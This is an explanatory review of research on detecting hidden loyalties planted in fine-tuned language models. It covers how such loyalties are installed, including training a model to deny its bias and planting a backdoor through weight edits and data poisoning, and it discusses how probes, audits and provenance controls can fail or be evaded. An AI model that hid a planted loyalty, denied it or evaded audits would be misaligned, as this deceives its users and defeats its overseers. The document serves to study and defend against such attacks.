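# Testing whether detectors of hidden loyalties in fine-tuned language models generalise

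## What a hidden loyalty is and what it means for a detector to generalise

A hidden loyalty is a language model's disposition to advance one actor's interests, which someone has deliberately trained into the model without telling the people who operate, use or inspect it. Much of the literature calls it a "secret loyalty". Researchers worry about hidden loyalties because governments and AI developers now use language models in national security, policy and the development of further models, and well-resourced actors have a growing incentive to influence those models covertly, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) argues.

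Researchers study how to detect hidden loyalties by training models to have loyalties that the researchers choose. They develop a detection method on some of these models and test it on the rest. The problem of generalisation is whether a method that succeeds in this test would also detect a loyalty that someone else planted, for a different beneficiary and by different means. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a new case.

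### What the definition takes in and leaves out

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the favoured actor the principal, and give an adversary state and an executive at an AI company as examples. They think defenders can make use of the fact that a specific principal exists. A model that secretly flatters every user has a hidden behaviour but no principal, so it falls outside the definition. So does a shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's own goods under published instructions, because its loyalty is not hidden. A model that came to favour a famous brand through training on ordinary web text has a bias rather than a hidden loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose.

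The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that in July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, although its standing instructions did not tell it to. xAI called the behaviour unintended and said the model had reasoned from the knowledge of who built it. If so, the case resembles a hidden loyalty but lacks the deliberate training that the definition requires.

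In an invented example, a company uses a language model as an assistant to compare suppliers' quotes for office goods. Somebody with access to the training process has made the assistant favour one supplier, Tarrow Paper, whenever an order exceeds £10,000 and the competing quotes are close. On such orders the assistant tends to rank Tarrow first and gives plausible reasons, such as delivery times or stock levels. On smaller orders it ranks the quotes as any other assistant would, and it denies preferring any supplier if a buyer asks. Tarrow is the principal. The activation condition is the circumstance in which the loyalty shows in the model's behaviour, here a large order with close quotes.

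Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as a shift in probabilities, which makes it measurable. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the unmodified assistant recommends Tarrow in situation *x*, and *q*(*x*) the same probability for the loyal assistant. The loyalty is a difference *q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) that is clearly positive where the activation condition holds and close to zero everywhere else. If the unmodified assistant recommends Tarrow in 50% of close contests for large orders and the loyal one in 80%, the difference is 0.3. Either assistant could have produced any one of these recommendations, so an auditor who reads a single conversation has almost no evidence of the loyalty. Reading a hundred conversations about small orders would hardly help, because the two assistants behave almost identically there.

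A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers give a known hidden behaviour so that they can test detection methods on it. It can be compared with a matched control, which is a model trained in the same way but without the hidden behaviour. For the procurement assistant, a matched control would be trained for the same amount on the same sort of purchasing conversations, but those conversations would not favour Tarrow.

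### Breadth of activation and breadth of action

Hidden loyalties differ greatly in how much they leave the model to decide. Kwon and colleagues classify them along two dimensions, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Forethought's summary of their paper, describes the ends of each. Breadth of activation ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model continuously assessing its context. Breadth of action ranges from one action fixed in advance to actions the model chooses itself.

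The classic backdoor is at the narrow end of both. A backdoor is a trained or edited-in behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In its simplest form, the trigger and the response are both fixed. For example, an assistant might output "choose Tarrow" whenever the order number contains a certain code. A broad loyalty is at the other end of both. An assistant with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in all its work. It might draft tender specifications that only Tarrow can meet, or delay a reply to a rival, without being specifically told to do either.

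Narrow loyalties lie between the two, though nearer to the backdoor. The original procurement assistant's loyalty is narrow. It activates in a type of situation that a buyer can describe in countless ways, and the assistant's wording varies too, but the effect is always to skew a comparison in Tarrow's favour. Lamerton and Roger's models also have narrow loyalties. They encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user already holds views of a certain kind. Lamerton and Roger place fixed-trigger backdoors, narrow loyalties and full loyalties on a single scale of increasing generality. The two-dimensional scheme can also describe mixed cases, such as an assistant that behaves impeccably until it reads a password and then uses its own judgement on Tarrow's behalf, or one that inserts the same sentence of praise for Tarrow into every document it writes.

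A detector that works by reconstructing a trigger string can search for one in the backdoor, but it may find nothing in the broad loyalty, which has no such string. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a forum essay, reproduces the chart of Kwon and colleagues and places the greatest concern at its top and right edges. Detectors can be tested only on loyalties that somebody has managed to build, and it is unsettled whether researchers can build ones as broad as those at the chart's edges. In MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, Lamerton and Kwon list how broadly a model organism can activate and act among the questions for the research stream they supervise.

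### How a loyalty gets into a model

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) towards a particular behaviour. Fine-tuning is the usual way to make a model organism, because it costs little and anyone with an openly released model can do it.

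Researchers usually do not adjust all the weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices inside each layer. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, the adapted layer uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the number in *W*. The adapter in this example has rank 16, the same rank that Lamerton and Roger used. The method saves computing resources and works well, but it restricts the mathematical form of the whole change, and an attacker with full control over training would not face that restriction.

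The installation method is how a behaviour was put into the model, including the choice of training material. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of training material to build 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on. The collection covers 14 behaviours. One is a loyalty as defined here, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Most of the others, such as inventing citations, have no principal.

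Training on demonstrations means training the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves in the desired way. Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 such conversations for each behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model would otherwise behave normally. Installing the Tarrow loyalty this way would mean writing thousands of conversations in which the assistant compares quotes and favours Tarrow.

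Training on synthetic documents uses machine-written texts that state, as established fact, that a certain assistant has a certain habit. The model then tends to show the habit when told that it is that assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 such documents about invented evaluations of an invented model, PRISM-4. For Tarrow, the texts might be trade-press articles and test reports that remark on the assistant's partiality. The texts need not contain an example of the behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found in preliminary work that documents which merely discuss a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring can raise or lower that tendency. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that such training often, though not always, implants what they count as a genuine belief.

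In preference-based training, the trainer marks sample answers as good or bad, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the good ones and less likely to give answers like the bad ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used one such technique, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), to make their models conceal a behaviour they already had. The bad examples were transcripts in which a model confessed, and the good examples were the same transcripts rewritten to remove the confession. In the procurement case, an attacker could use preference-based training to install the tilt, by marking recommendations of Tarrow as good, or to teach the assistant to deny the tilt afterwards. An attacker can also edit weights directly, by calculating a change to them without any training examples.

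### What an auditor can see

How an auditor can look for a hidden loyalty depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box from white-box access. A black-box auditor can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs. A white-box auditor can also inspect its inner workings, including its weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text). A black-box auditor of the procurement assistant might submit hundreds of pairs of quotes, swap the suppliers' names and count how often Tarrow wins. A white-box auditor could also compare the assistant's activations with those of another model. The paper also describes access to training data, code and documentation, which might show whether the assistant has a hidden loyalty without the auditor having to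 query it.

The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. For each text, the auditor records the activations at some layer as a list of numbers *h*, and the probe computes a score *w*·*h* + *b*, a weighted sum plus a constant. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is high for texts run through loyal models and low for texts run through clean ones. A probe can be extremely accurate on the models that supplied its training data, but this doesn't show which difference between the loyal and clean models its score depends on.

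Auditors also differ in what they are told beforehand. The affordance level of a test is how much the auditor knows or may use. The Tarrow loyalty is harder to find for an auditor who knows only that a model may have a hidden objective than for one who has been told that Tarrow is the suspected beneficiary. Detection rates from different affordance levels are therefore not directly comparable.

### Scoring a detector

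Most detectors give each model a score, and the user must choose the threshold at which a model counts as suspect. Suppose a detector scores four loyal models 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five clean models 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the user flags every model that scores 6 or more, they catch three of the four loyal models, so the sensitivity is 75 per cent. They also wrongly flag one of the five clean models, so the false-positive rate is 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers the false-positive rate to zero and the sensitivity to 50 per cent.

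AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen loyal model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, pairing each of the four loyal models with each of the five clean ones gives 20 pairs. The loyal models that scored 9 and 8 each scored above all five clean models, the one that scored 6 scored above four, and the one that scored 3 scored above two. That makes 16 of the 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

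A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail to generalise. Suppose that another installation method adds 3 points to every loyal and clean model's score. The AUROC remains 0.80 because the order of the scores does not change, but the old threshold of 6 now flags all four loyal models and three of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 60 per cent. Researchers can compute an AUROC over models, as here, or over prompts run through one loyal model and one control. In the second case, even a perfect result on 1,000 prompts is evidence about only one pair of models.

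### Ways in which a test case can be new

A held-out case is a model, principal or installation method that played no part in building or tuning the detector. A detector transfers to a new kind of case if it succeeds on cases of that kind without having been tuned on any. Neither term is informative unless we say what changed between tuning and test, and there are at least six possibilities. In the table, the detector was tuned on the original Tarrow assistant, which was trained on demonstrations.

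| What is new | A test case in the supplier example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The same assistant, with purchase requests that the makers did not use in tuning |
| Activation condition | An assistant that favours Tarrow on urgent orders instead of large ones |
| Principal | An assistant that favours a rival paper supplier |
| Category of principal | An assistant that favours a political party or a state |
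| Installation method | A Tarrow loyalty that comes from synthetic documents |
| Base model | A Tarrow loyalty in a model from a different developer |

An experiment by Lamerton and Roger gives some evidence for distinguishing a new principal from a new category of principal. They trained one model without any examples of when to hold back, and it also acted for other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly for those politically similar to the intended one. They suggest the model may have learned a loyalty to a category. If so, testing a detector on a second politician from the same camp is a less novel test than it appears, and testing it on a company or a state is considerably harder.

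On installation methods, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with a single training configuration risks creating false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. Their collection varies the training, but their main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and they acknowledge that their tools may perform differently on others. Every additional axis multiplies the number of models to train, so most experiments vary one or two and hold the rest fixed. If an experiment changes several at once, such as the principal and the base model, and the detector fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

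Success on new prompts for the same model is the weakest form of generalisation, because any peculiarity of that model's weights can affect the results on every prompt. Suppose that the training on demonstrations also left the Tarrow assistant with a tendency to write short paragraphs, or shifted its activations slightly in one direction whatever the topic. A probe could use either trait to tell the assistant from a clean model, and it would keep succeeding on new purchase requests, or on requests for poems, without detecting anything about Tarrow. Even a thousand new prompts would show only that the trait is stable in this model, not that other loyal models share it. In practice, an auditor has to test a suspect model that the probe was not trained on.

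## Three views of what detection tests can establish

Even if a detector passes such a test by identifying loyal models that were not used to tune it, researchers would disagree about what this shows about detecting a loyalty that someone else planted. Their arguments support three broad views, and several researchers hold parts of more than one.

On the foothold view, a hidden loyalty has a structure that defenders can look for, because the model must treat one identifiable actor differently from others. On the sampling view, a detection score depends as much on the model organisms tested as on the method, so success on one family of model organisms gives little assurance about others. On the provenance view, nobody can establish that a finished model has no hidden loyalty by examining it, so assurance has to come largely from control over the data and the weights.

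### The foothold view

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) contrasts hidden loyalties with harmful dispositions that emerge from training without anyone intending them. A hidden loyalty has a specific beneficiary, whereas a model with an accidental aim might pursue almost anything. The paper calls this "a distinct but tractable defensive foothold". An auditor can test whether the model favours a particular government, company or person, without having to ask whether it has any hidden aim at all.

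An auditor can investigate that question by experiment. The auditor who swaps suppliers' names on pairs of quotes is already doing so. Another experiment is to make the same borderline request in the name of each candidate principal and compare how often the model complies. If a loyal model takes instructions from its principal, it must be able to recognise that principal, so an auditor might impersonate the principal and watch for a change in behaviour. A competent attacker could train the model to ignore crude versions of these tests, but the auditor still knows what would count as a positive result.

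*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay by Dave Banerjee, adds several reasons for optimism. The first is that there are few plausible principals. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority ones: senior officials in adversary states, officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training infrastructure would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones. These figures are guesses, and they cover principals who might use a loyal model to seize power, so neither list would include Tarrow Paper.

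A short list makes the search practical, but each added name raises the chance of a false alarm. If the test for each principal has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and the errors are independent, a clean model has a 22 per cent chance of failing at least one of 25 tests (1 − 0.99²⁵), and an auditor who tests 2,000 names should expect about 20 false alarms. The auditor must also find the condition that activates the loyalty. An auditor who correctly suspects Tarrow but tries only orders of £5,000 will find nothing.

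Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch a loyalty only once per principal. If they trace it to whoever planted it, they can dismiss or prosecute that person and keep them away from other AI companies. An accidental disposition does not give them this chance, since the next training run may produce it again. He accepts that the argument is weaker against states, which are hard to prosecute or expel from a network.

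If he is right, even a poor detector could be useful against an attacker who has to try repeatedly. If its misses are independent, a detector with a sensitivity of 30 per cent has a 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, chance of missing five attempts in a row. But if it fails because it cannot recognise the attacker's installation method, it will probably miss all five.

Banerjee also proposes comparing models from different companies. A single principal is unlikely to have compromised every developer, so a government could give the same problem to several models and investigate where they disagree. This is perhaps his most promising argument for generalisation, because the comparison needs no detector tuned on model organisms and does not depend on how the loyalty was installed. The comparison fails if one actor compromises all the companies, or if one company gets so far ahead that no comparable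 model exists. Banerjee thinks this second outcome is more likely than not. Models also disagree for reasons unrelated to loyalty, and a slight preference for Tarrow could easily look like a difference in judgement about delivery times.

Banerjee's remaining technical argument concerns the use of model organisms. Defenders who know or can guess the attacker's procedure can run it themselves, study the resulting models and look for the same signature in other models. The attacker will also often want to check that the loyalty has taken hold, and defenders might discover the same check. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since he says only that a method of installing a loyalty may come with a method of detecting it, not that it is likely to.

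The foothold view still needs evidence that favouring a principal leaves a recognisable trace inside the model. Language models encode much about Russia and Microsoft without being loyal to either, so an auditor would have to distinguish loyalty from ordinary information about the principal. A narrow loyalty might also be little more than a learned association between one kind of situation and one kind of answer, with no general representation of what the principal wants. Kwon and colleagues treat the matter as open. Forethought lists as a research direction whether interpretability methods, which try to explain a model's internal workings, can detect hidden loyalties at all.

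### The sampling view

Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which way of training a test model best approximates the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. They therefore warn about false confidence and recommend trying each tool on many kinds of test model. In their collection, the tools that helped on one kind of model often failed to help on another.

An invented example shows why an average can mislead. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of loyal models trained on synthetic documents and 30 per cent of those trained on demonstrations. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give it a sensitivity of 60 per cent. If three-quarters of the models came from synthetic documents, the figure would be 75 per cent, although the detector had not changed. In general, the overall sensitivity is

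*S* = π₁*s*₁ + π₂*s*₂ + … + πₙ*s*ₙ,

where *s*ₖ is the sensitivity for installation method *k* and πₖ is the share of loyal models made by that method. The makers of a benchmark choose the shares in their test. Outside it, attackers choose them, and an attacker who has seen the results would use demonstrations. The relevant figure is then 30 per cent. If the attacker uses a method that nobody has tested, there is no figure. Building another thousand models from synthetic documents would make the estimate of 90 per cent more precise, but would not help with either problem.

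Model organisms may also be unusually easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they instilled behaviours in their models explicitly through narrow fine-tuning, and that models whose concerning behaviour emerges more diffusely may be harder to audit. This applies less directly to hidden loyalties, because a real attacker would also instil the behaviour deliberately. However, an attacker with access to months of training could spread the loyalty training over that period, whereas most researchers add the loyalty in one short fine-tuning run at the end.

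The score also depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their tools to a language model acting as an automated auditor, and found that tools which surfaced good evidence on their own did not always help the auditor identify the hidden behaviour. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool, and sometimes it followed misleading output or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A tool may therefore score low because of a weakness in the auditor.

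The case for caution is even stronger for tools designed to find triggers. Neural Cleanse, an early detector for image classifiers, computes the smallest change to the input that would produce each label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, a planted trigger has probably created a shortcut to that label. The method can work without the auditor knowing the trigger, but only if such a shortcut exists.

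The method may not find what it looks for in the Tarrow loyalty, because no fixed wording activates it, and a broad loyalty gives the method even less to find. A scanner's perfect record on fixed triggers would not be evidence that it can detect either loyalty.

Supporters of the foothold view can accept all of this. They would say that if there is no trigger to reconstruct, auditors should look for the principal instead. Whether that search would generalise depends partly on how models come to be loyal. One argument is that a large model already contains information about well-known actors and their aims, and that its training data includes many accounts of people who hid their partiality. Training would then only have to connect this information to a cue, and loyalties to different principals might share many internal mechanisms. The opposing argument is that a lasting disposition to pursue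 somebody's interests is much harder to instil than a link between a trigger and a response. In that case, different training methods might produce quite different mechanisms. Only experiments that vary the principal and the training can settle this.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend widening the range of targets, and they released their models so that others could test more tools. They do not take the sampling view to its extreme, which would make every test worthless because no test includes future cases. Repeated success across very different installation methods ought to raise confidence in a detector, even if testing can never cover every method an attacker might invent.

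### The provenance view

Tom Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note published by Forethought, considers attackers who insert harmful examples into training data. Davidson starts with the security of the company that trains the model and describes three levels of protection. Under Plan C, the company audits the trained model but does not reliably stop anyone from replacing it afterwards. Plan B adds protection against swapping the deployed model's weights or its standing prompt. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the data that went into training.

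Davidson suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C. An attacker could then bypass the detector by letting a clean model pass the audit and deploying one with a hidden loyalty in its place. He expects that even Plan B would eventually fail to stop catastrophic attacks, and regards Plan A as the long-term solution. Under Plan A, the company would have a complete record of the training data, which it could use to filter out poisoned examples before training and to guide its audits afterwards.

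He nevertheless wants much more research on detection. In his proposed experiments, a red team plants a harmful behaviour and a blue team tries to find it. The blue team keeps its methods unchanged while the red team looks for a way past them, and the red team gets more access if it keeps failing. Once an attack succeeds, the red team keeps its strategy unchanged while the blue team improves its defences. Davidson hopes that repeating this process will produce methods that generalise to new attacks. He would devote roughly 55 per cent of additional research effort to Plan B, 40 per cent to Plan A and 5 per cent to Plan C.

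Davidson also guesses that black-box audits could probably catch a hidden loyalty in today's models. Lamerton and Roger's work on narrow loyalties counts against this, because their black-box audits remained weak when the auditor did not know the principal. Monitoring the training data did find poisoned examples. Their work supports both the foothold view's emphasis on knowing whom to suspect and the provenance view's emphasis on data. Lamerton is also a co-author of the paper that claims a tractable foothold.

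Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, set out a fuller programme with four layers: infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing, and control during use. Control means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it may be compromised. They include it because they think it may never be possible to be certain of a model's integrity.

Some of the protection would come from ordinary cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one of a model's weights changes the hash. An operator can detect a swap by comparing the running model's hash with that of the approved version. During training, however, the weights change constantly, so there is no stable hash to compare. Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose signed records of intermediate versions. The most thorough records would include the weights, the batch of data and the random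 seed for every training step, so that an auditor could trace what happened. Banerjee and Aarne concede that storing all this would create major bottlenecks.

Banerjee also argues that the small number of principals makes loyalties easier to find. The positions are compatible, because a list of suspects improves model audits and the other layers protect against the audits' failures. But there is some tension between the two texts. In the essay, he suggests that highly realistic tests for named principals could catch a loyalty, while in *AI Integrity*, he and Aarne consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover sophisticated ones. They do think white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss.

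A demonstration by Microsoft shows why the original weights are valuable to an auditor. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. It needs no retraining, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told the outlet that AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look, but that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He said that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its unmodified weights. Lazarus plants a fixed-trigger backdoor, so an auditor can learn little from detecting it about loyalties that were trained into a model.

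Comparing a model with the original also works only if the original is clean. If an attacker poisoned the data from which the developer first trained the model, the loyalty is in both copies and comparing them does not reveal it. A signature has the same limitation, because it confirms only that a model is the one the developer approved, even if that model has a hidden loyalty.

Auditing the data is meant to close this gap, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that it is difficult. They start from an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker must insert a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, for the same amount to survive. That is still only 0.0003 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. A broad loyalty may need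 more examples than a simple backdoor, which would give the filter more to find. However, they also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when it had full information about how the poisoning worked.

Records also depend on the people who keep them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, and an executive is one of the principals that Kwon and colleagues worry about most. A company cannot easily reassure outsiders about an executive with logs that the executive controls. This is a reason to examine the model independently, even for someone who doubts that the examination could ever be conclusive.

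### Five questions that divide the views

The three views lead to different expectations about what experiments will find. These expectations follow fairly directly from the arguments for each view, though supporters have not written them down as formal forecasts.

| Question | Foothold view | Sampling view | Provenance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the detector respond to? | Special treatment of the principal, which should remain visible against matched controls | Often a by-product of the particular training | A feature that an informed attacker may be able to remove |
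| Does it work on new principals? | Yes, even on principals of another category | Perhaps on similar principals with the same training, with little assurance beyond that | Possibly, but attackers may choose principals that nobody listed |
| Does it work on new installation methods and attacks? | Largely, because every method must make the model favour someone | Often not, and results will vary widely between methods | Not reliably against attacks that someone designed to evade it |
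| Were the test cases truly held out? | A strict separation should reduce the score only slightly | A strict separation may reduce the score greatly | Even a strict separation leaves out attackers who have studied the detector |
| What follows when the detector finds nothing? | Useful evidence against loyalty to the principals tested | Evidence mainly against loyalties like those in the test | Little assurance without trustworthy records of data and weights |

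The meaning of a transfer result depends on the clean models used for comparison. Suppose researchers use the same method to train 20 models to favour 20 different companies, and a detector tuned on ten of them detects the other ten. This looks like transfer to new principals. But if the clean models had no fine-tuning, the detector may have picked up only the fine-tuning, in which case it would also flag models fine-tuned for a harmless task such as writing recipes. The result supports the foothold view only if matched controls have ruled out that explanation.

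New installation methods provide a harder test of the disagreement between the foothold and sampling views. A new recipe changes many of the by-products that a detector could have relied on but keeps the favouritism. If the detector still flags the loyal models, and does not flag matched controls trained with the new recipe, it is more likely to be responding to the loyalty. A failure is harder to interpret, because the new recipe may have produced a different internal mechanism or a loyalty too weak for anyone to detect. Researchers therefore also have to measure how strongly each model favours its principal.

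These experiments would be weak evidence against the provenance view unless the makers of the test models were trying to defeat the detector. Davidson proposes a more relevant test, in which the red team can practise against the detector before planting its loyalty. Even then, the blue team's success would be evidence only about attackers with no more skill, resources or access than that red team.

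## Whether a detector finds the loyalty or only the fine-tuning

A probe that distinguishes a loyal model from a clean one may be detecting some other effect of the fine-tuning rather than the trace that the foothold view depends on.

### How a probe can succeed without finding a loyalty

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two copies of one base model, one to be loyal to Tarrow and the other as a control. On a prompt *x*, the base model's activations are *h*(*x*), the loyal copy's are *h*(*x*) + *d*₁(*x*), and the control's are *h*(*x*) + *d*₂(*x*), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the changes that training made. The average of *d*₁(*x*) − *d*₂(*x*) over many prompts, *c*, is almost never zero. A probe whose weights point in the direction of *c* will score the loyal copy higher on average.

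How well the probe separates the copies depends on the size of this gap compared with the ordinary variation between prompts. If both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same spread, a gap of *g* standard deviations gives

AUROC = Φ(*g*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a gap of four gives 0.998. Large gaps are easy to produce because a probe adds up many small ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used in several loyalty experiments has 1,536 activations per token at each layer. If fine-tuning moved each of them by a tenth of a standard deviation, and they varied independently, the combined gap would be 0.1 × √1,536, or about 3.9 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.997. Real activations are correlated, so the figure is only illustrative, but nothing in the calculation refers to loyalty.

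A detector for fixed-trigger backdoors has already raised false alarms for a similar reason. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags any model that scores above the highest-scoring clean model in a reference group. It wrongly flagged two of six other clean models. Both had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step), and they scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

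Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged all 50 backdoored models in that run. The score of one model trained at double the learning rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. The original scores had therefore partly measured training settings such as the learning rate. The error showed up only because someone had trained clean models with unusual settings.

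### LoyalLens and the missing comparison

In *LoyalLens*, 2vane tried to rule out irrelevant differences by making the loyal model and its control almost identical. Both models learned from the same prompts and decisions, and their training data differed only in about 120 answer tokens, which favoured an invented principal in one version and were neutral in the other. LoyalLens is an unreviewed project from a research sprint in July 2026, and its main experiments use the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

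2vane then trained a probe to tell the two models apart by their activations on identical prompts. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. 2vane reports the same result on a second small model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

The design improves on comparing a loyal model with its original base model. Effects of the shared training material, such as a habit of giving short answers, should be similar in both fine-tuned models and largely cancel out. 2vane anticipates the objection that a perfect score only shows that two fine-tuned models can be told apart, and replies that with such a small difference in the data "nothing else can be driving it".

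The reply establishes less than 2vane claims. If the training runs were otherwise identical, the 120 tokens caused the separation. But they could have made the model favour the principal, made the principal's name more prominent in its activations, or just changed the course of training slightly and so shifted the activations in some arbitrary direction. A probe could use any of these effects.

Another pair of models would help decide between these interpretations. A researcher could train both on the same shared corpus, except for about 120 answer tokens unrelated to any principal, so that one model always recommends butter in recipes and the other oil. If a probe separated this pair with an AUROC of 1.00 on unrelated prompts, the LoyalLens score would not be evidence of loyalty in particular. If the probe reached only 0.6, 2vane's interpretation would be much stronger.

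The project's README lists permutation tests, grouped cross-validation and unspecified "nulls", but no pair of this kind. A permutation test shuffles the labels to measure how often a score that good would occur by chance. Grouped cross-validation keeps related prompts together so that the probe cannot succeed by memorising them. Both help to show that the two models differ, but neither can show that the difference is loyalty rather than some other effect of fine-tuning.

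The probe's perfect score on unrelated prompts is also ambiguous. If the probe is detecting the loyalty on these prompts, an auditor would not need to find the activation condition. But a narrow loyalty should have little effect while the model discusses something else, and a constant shift from fine-tuning could produce the same score. 2vane reports that the probe's direction does not transfer to other principals. This fits a constant shift, but it also fits a loyalty that each model represents in its own way.

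2vane compares the probe's perfect score with the black-box audits by Lamerton and Roger, which had a detection rate of zero at the lower affordance levels, according to the README. 2vane attributes the difference to access, but the probe also had labelled examples from the loyal model and a matched control, neither of which a real auditor would normally have.

LoyalLens includes a second analysis that comes closer to the question of loyalty. 2vane calls it the Principal Exchange Rate and fits the equation

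*y* = *α* + *β*·*m* + *γ*·*c*

to the model's choices between two options. Here *y* is how strongly the model favours the principal, measured by the difference in log-probability between the options, *m* is how much the principal has at stake, and *c* is a further feature of the decision. The constant *α* represents liking for the principal. The slope *β* represents how far the principal's stakes give the model a reason to act.

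Suppose the Tarrow assistant chooses Tarrow with 80 per cent probability. Its log-probability margin in favour of Tarrow is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If *β* is zero, the margin stays at 1.39 whether Tarrow would gain £100 or £10,000 from the order. If *β* is positive, the margin increases with the potential gain. 2vane subtracts the control's coefficients from the loyal model's, which removes any preference both models share.

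2vane found that models fine-tuned from both base models favoured the principal, but the strength of that preference did not depend on the stakes. A constant preference can still advance a principal's interests, so these models can still count as having narrow loyalties. But the result suggests that they learned to prefer a name rather than to pursue what would benefit the principal. A detector tuned on such models has little chance to learn what a broader loyalty looks like, even if its AUROC is perfect.

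### Traces that narrow training leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that ordinary features of fine-tuning can dominate a model's activations. It covers 33 model organisms, none with a hidden loyalty, based on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others gave harmful advice, expressed a love of cats or kept a word secret in a guessing game.

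The team ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they recorded the difference between the two versions' activations at a middle layer and averaged it over the samples. For each model, this gave five lists of numbers, one per token.

They read these differences in two ways. Patchscope inserts the average difference into a model as it processes a prompt and records which words the model then predicts. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of organism and the base model. Steering adds a scaled copy of the difference to the activations while the model answers a request. When the team asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, steering produced text about cat coffee.

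Minder and colleagues gave this evidence to an automated investigator based on GPT-5. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms with five exchanges with the models, and for 82 per cent with none. An investigator without the activation evidence did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges.

The traces seem to come from narrow training. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces, and training on a somewhat broader subject left weaker ones. The team could still read the narrow traces when it compared the organisms with the base models from before chat training, even though that comparison also included the changes made by chat training.

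The team's explanation is overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, the team took the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data for all three models tested. It also improved predictions on ordinary text for the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would imply, but the result for Gemma was unclear.

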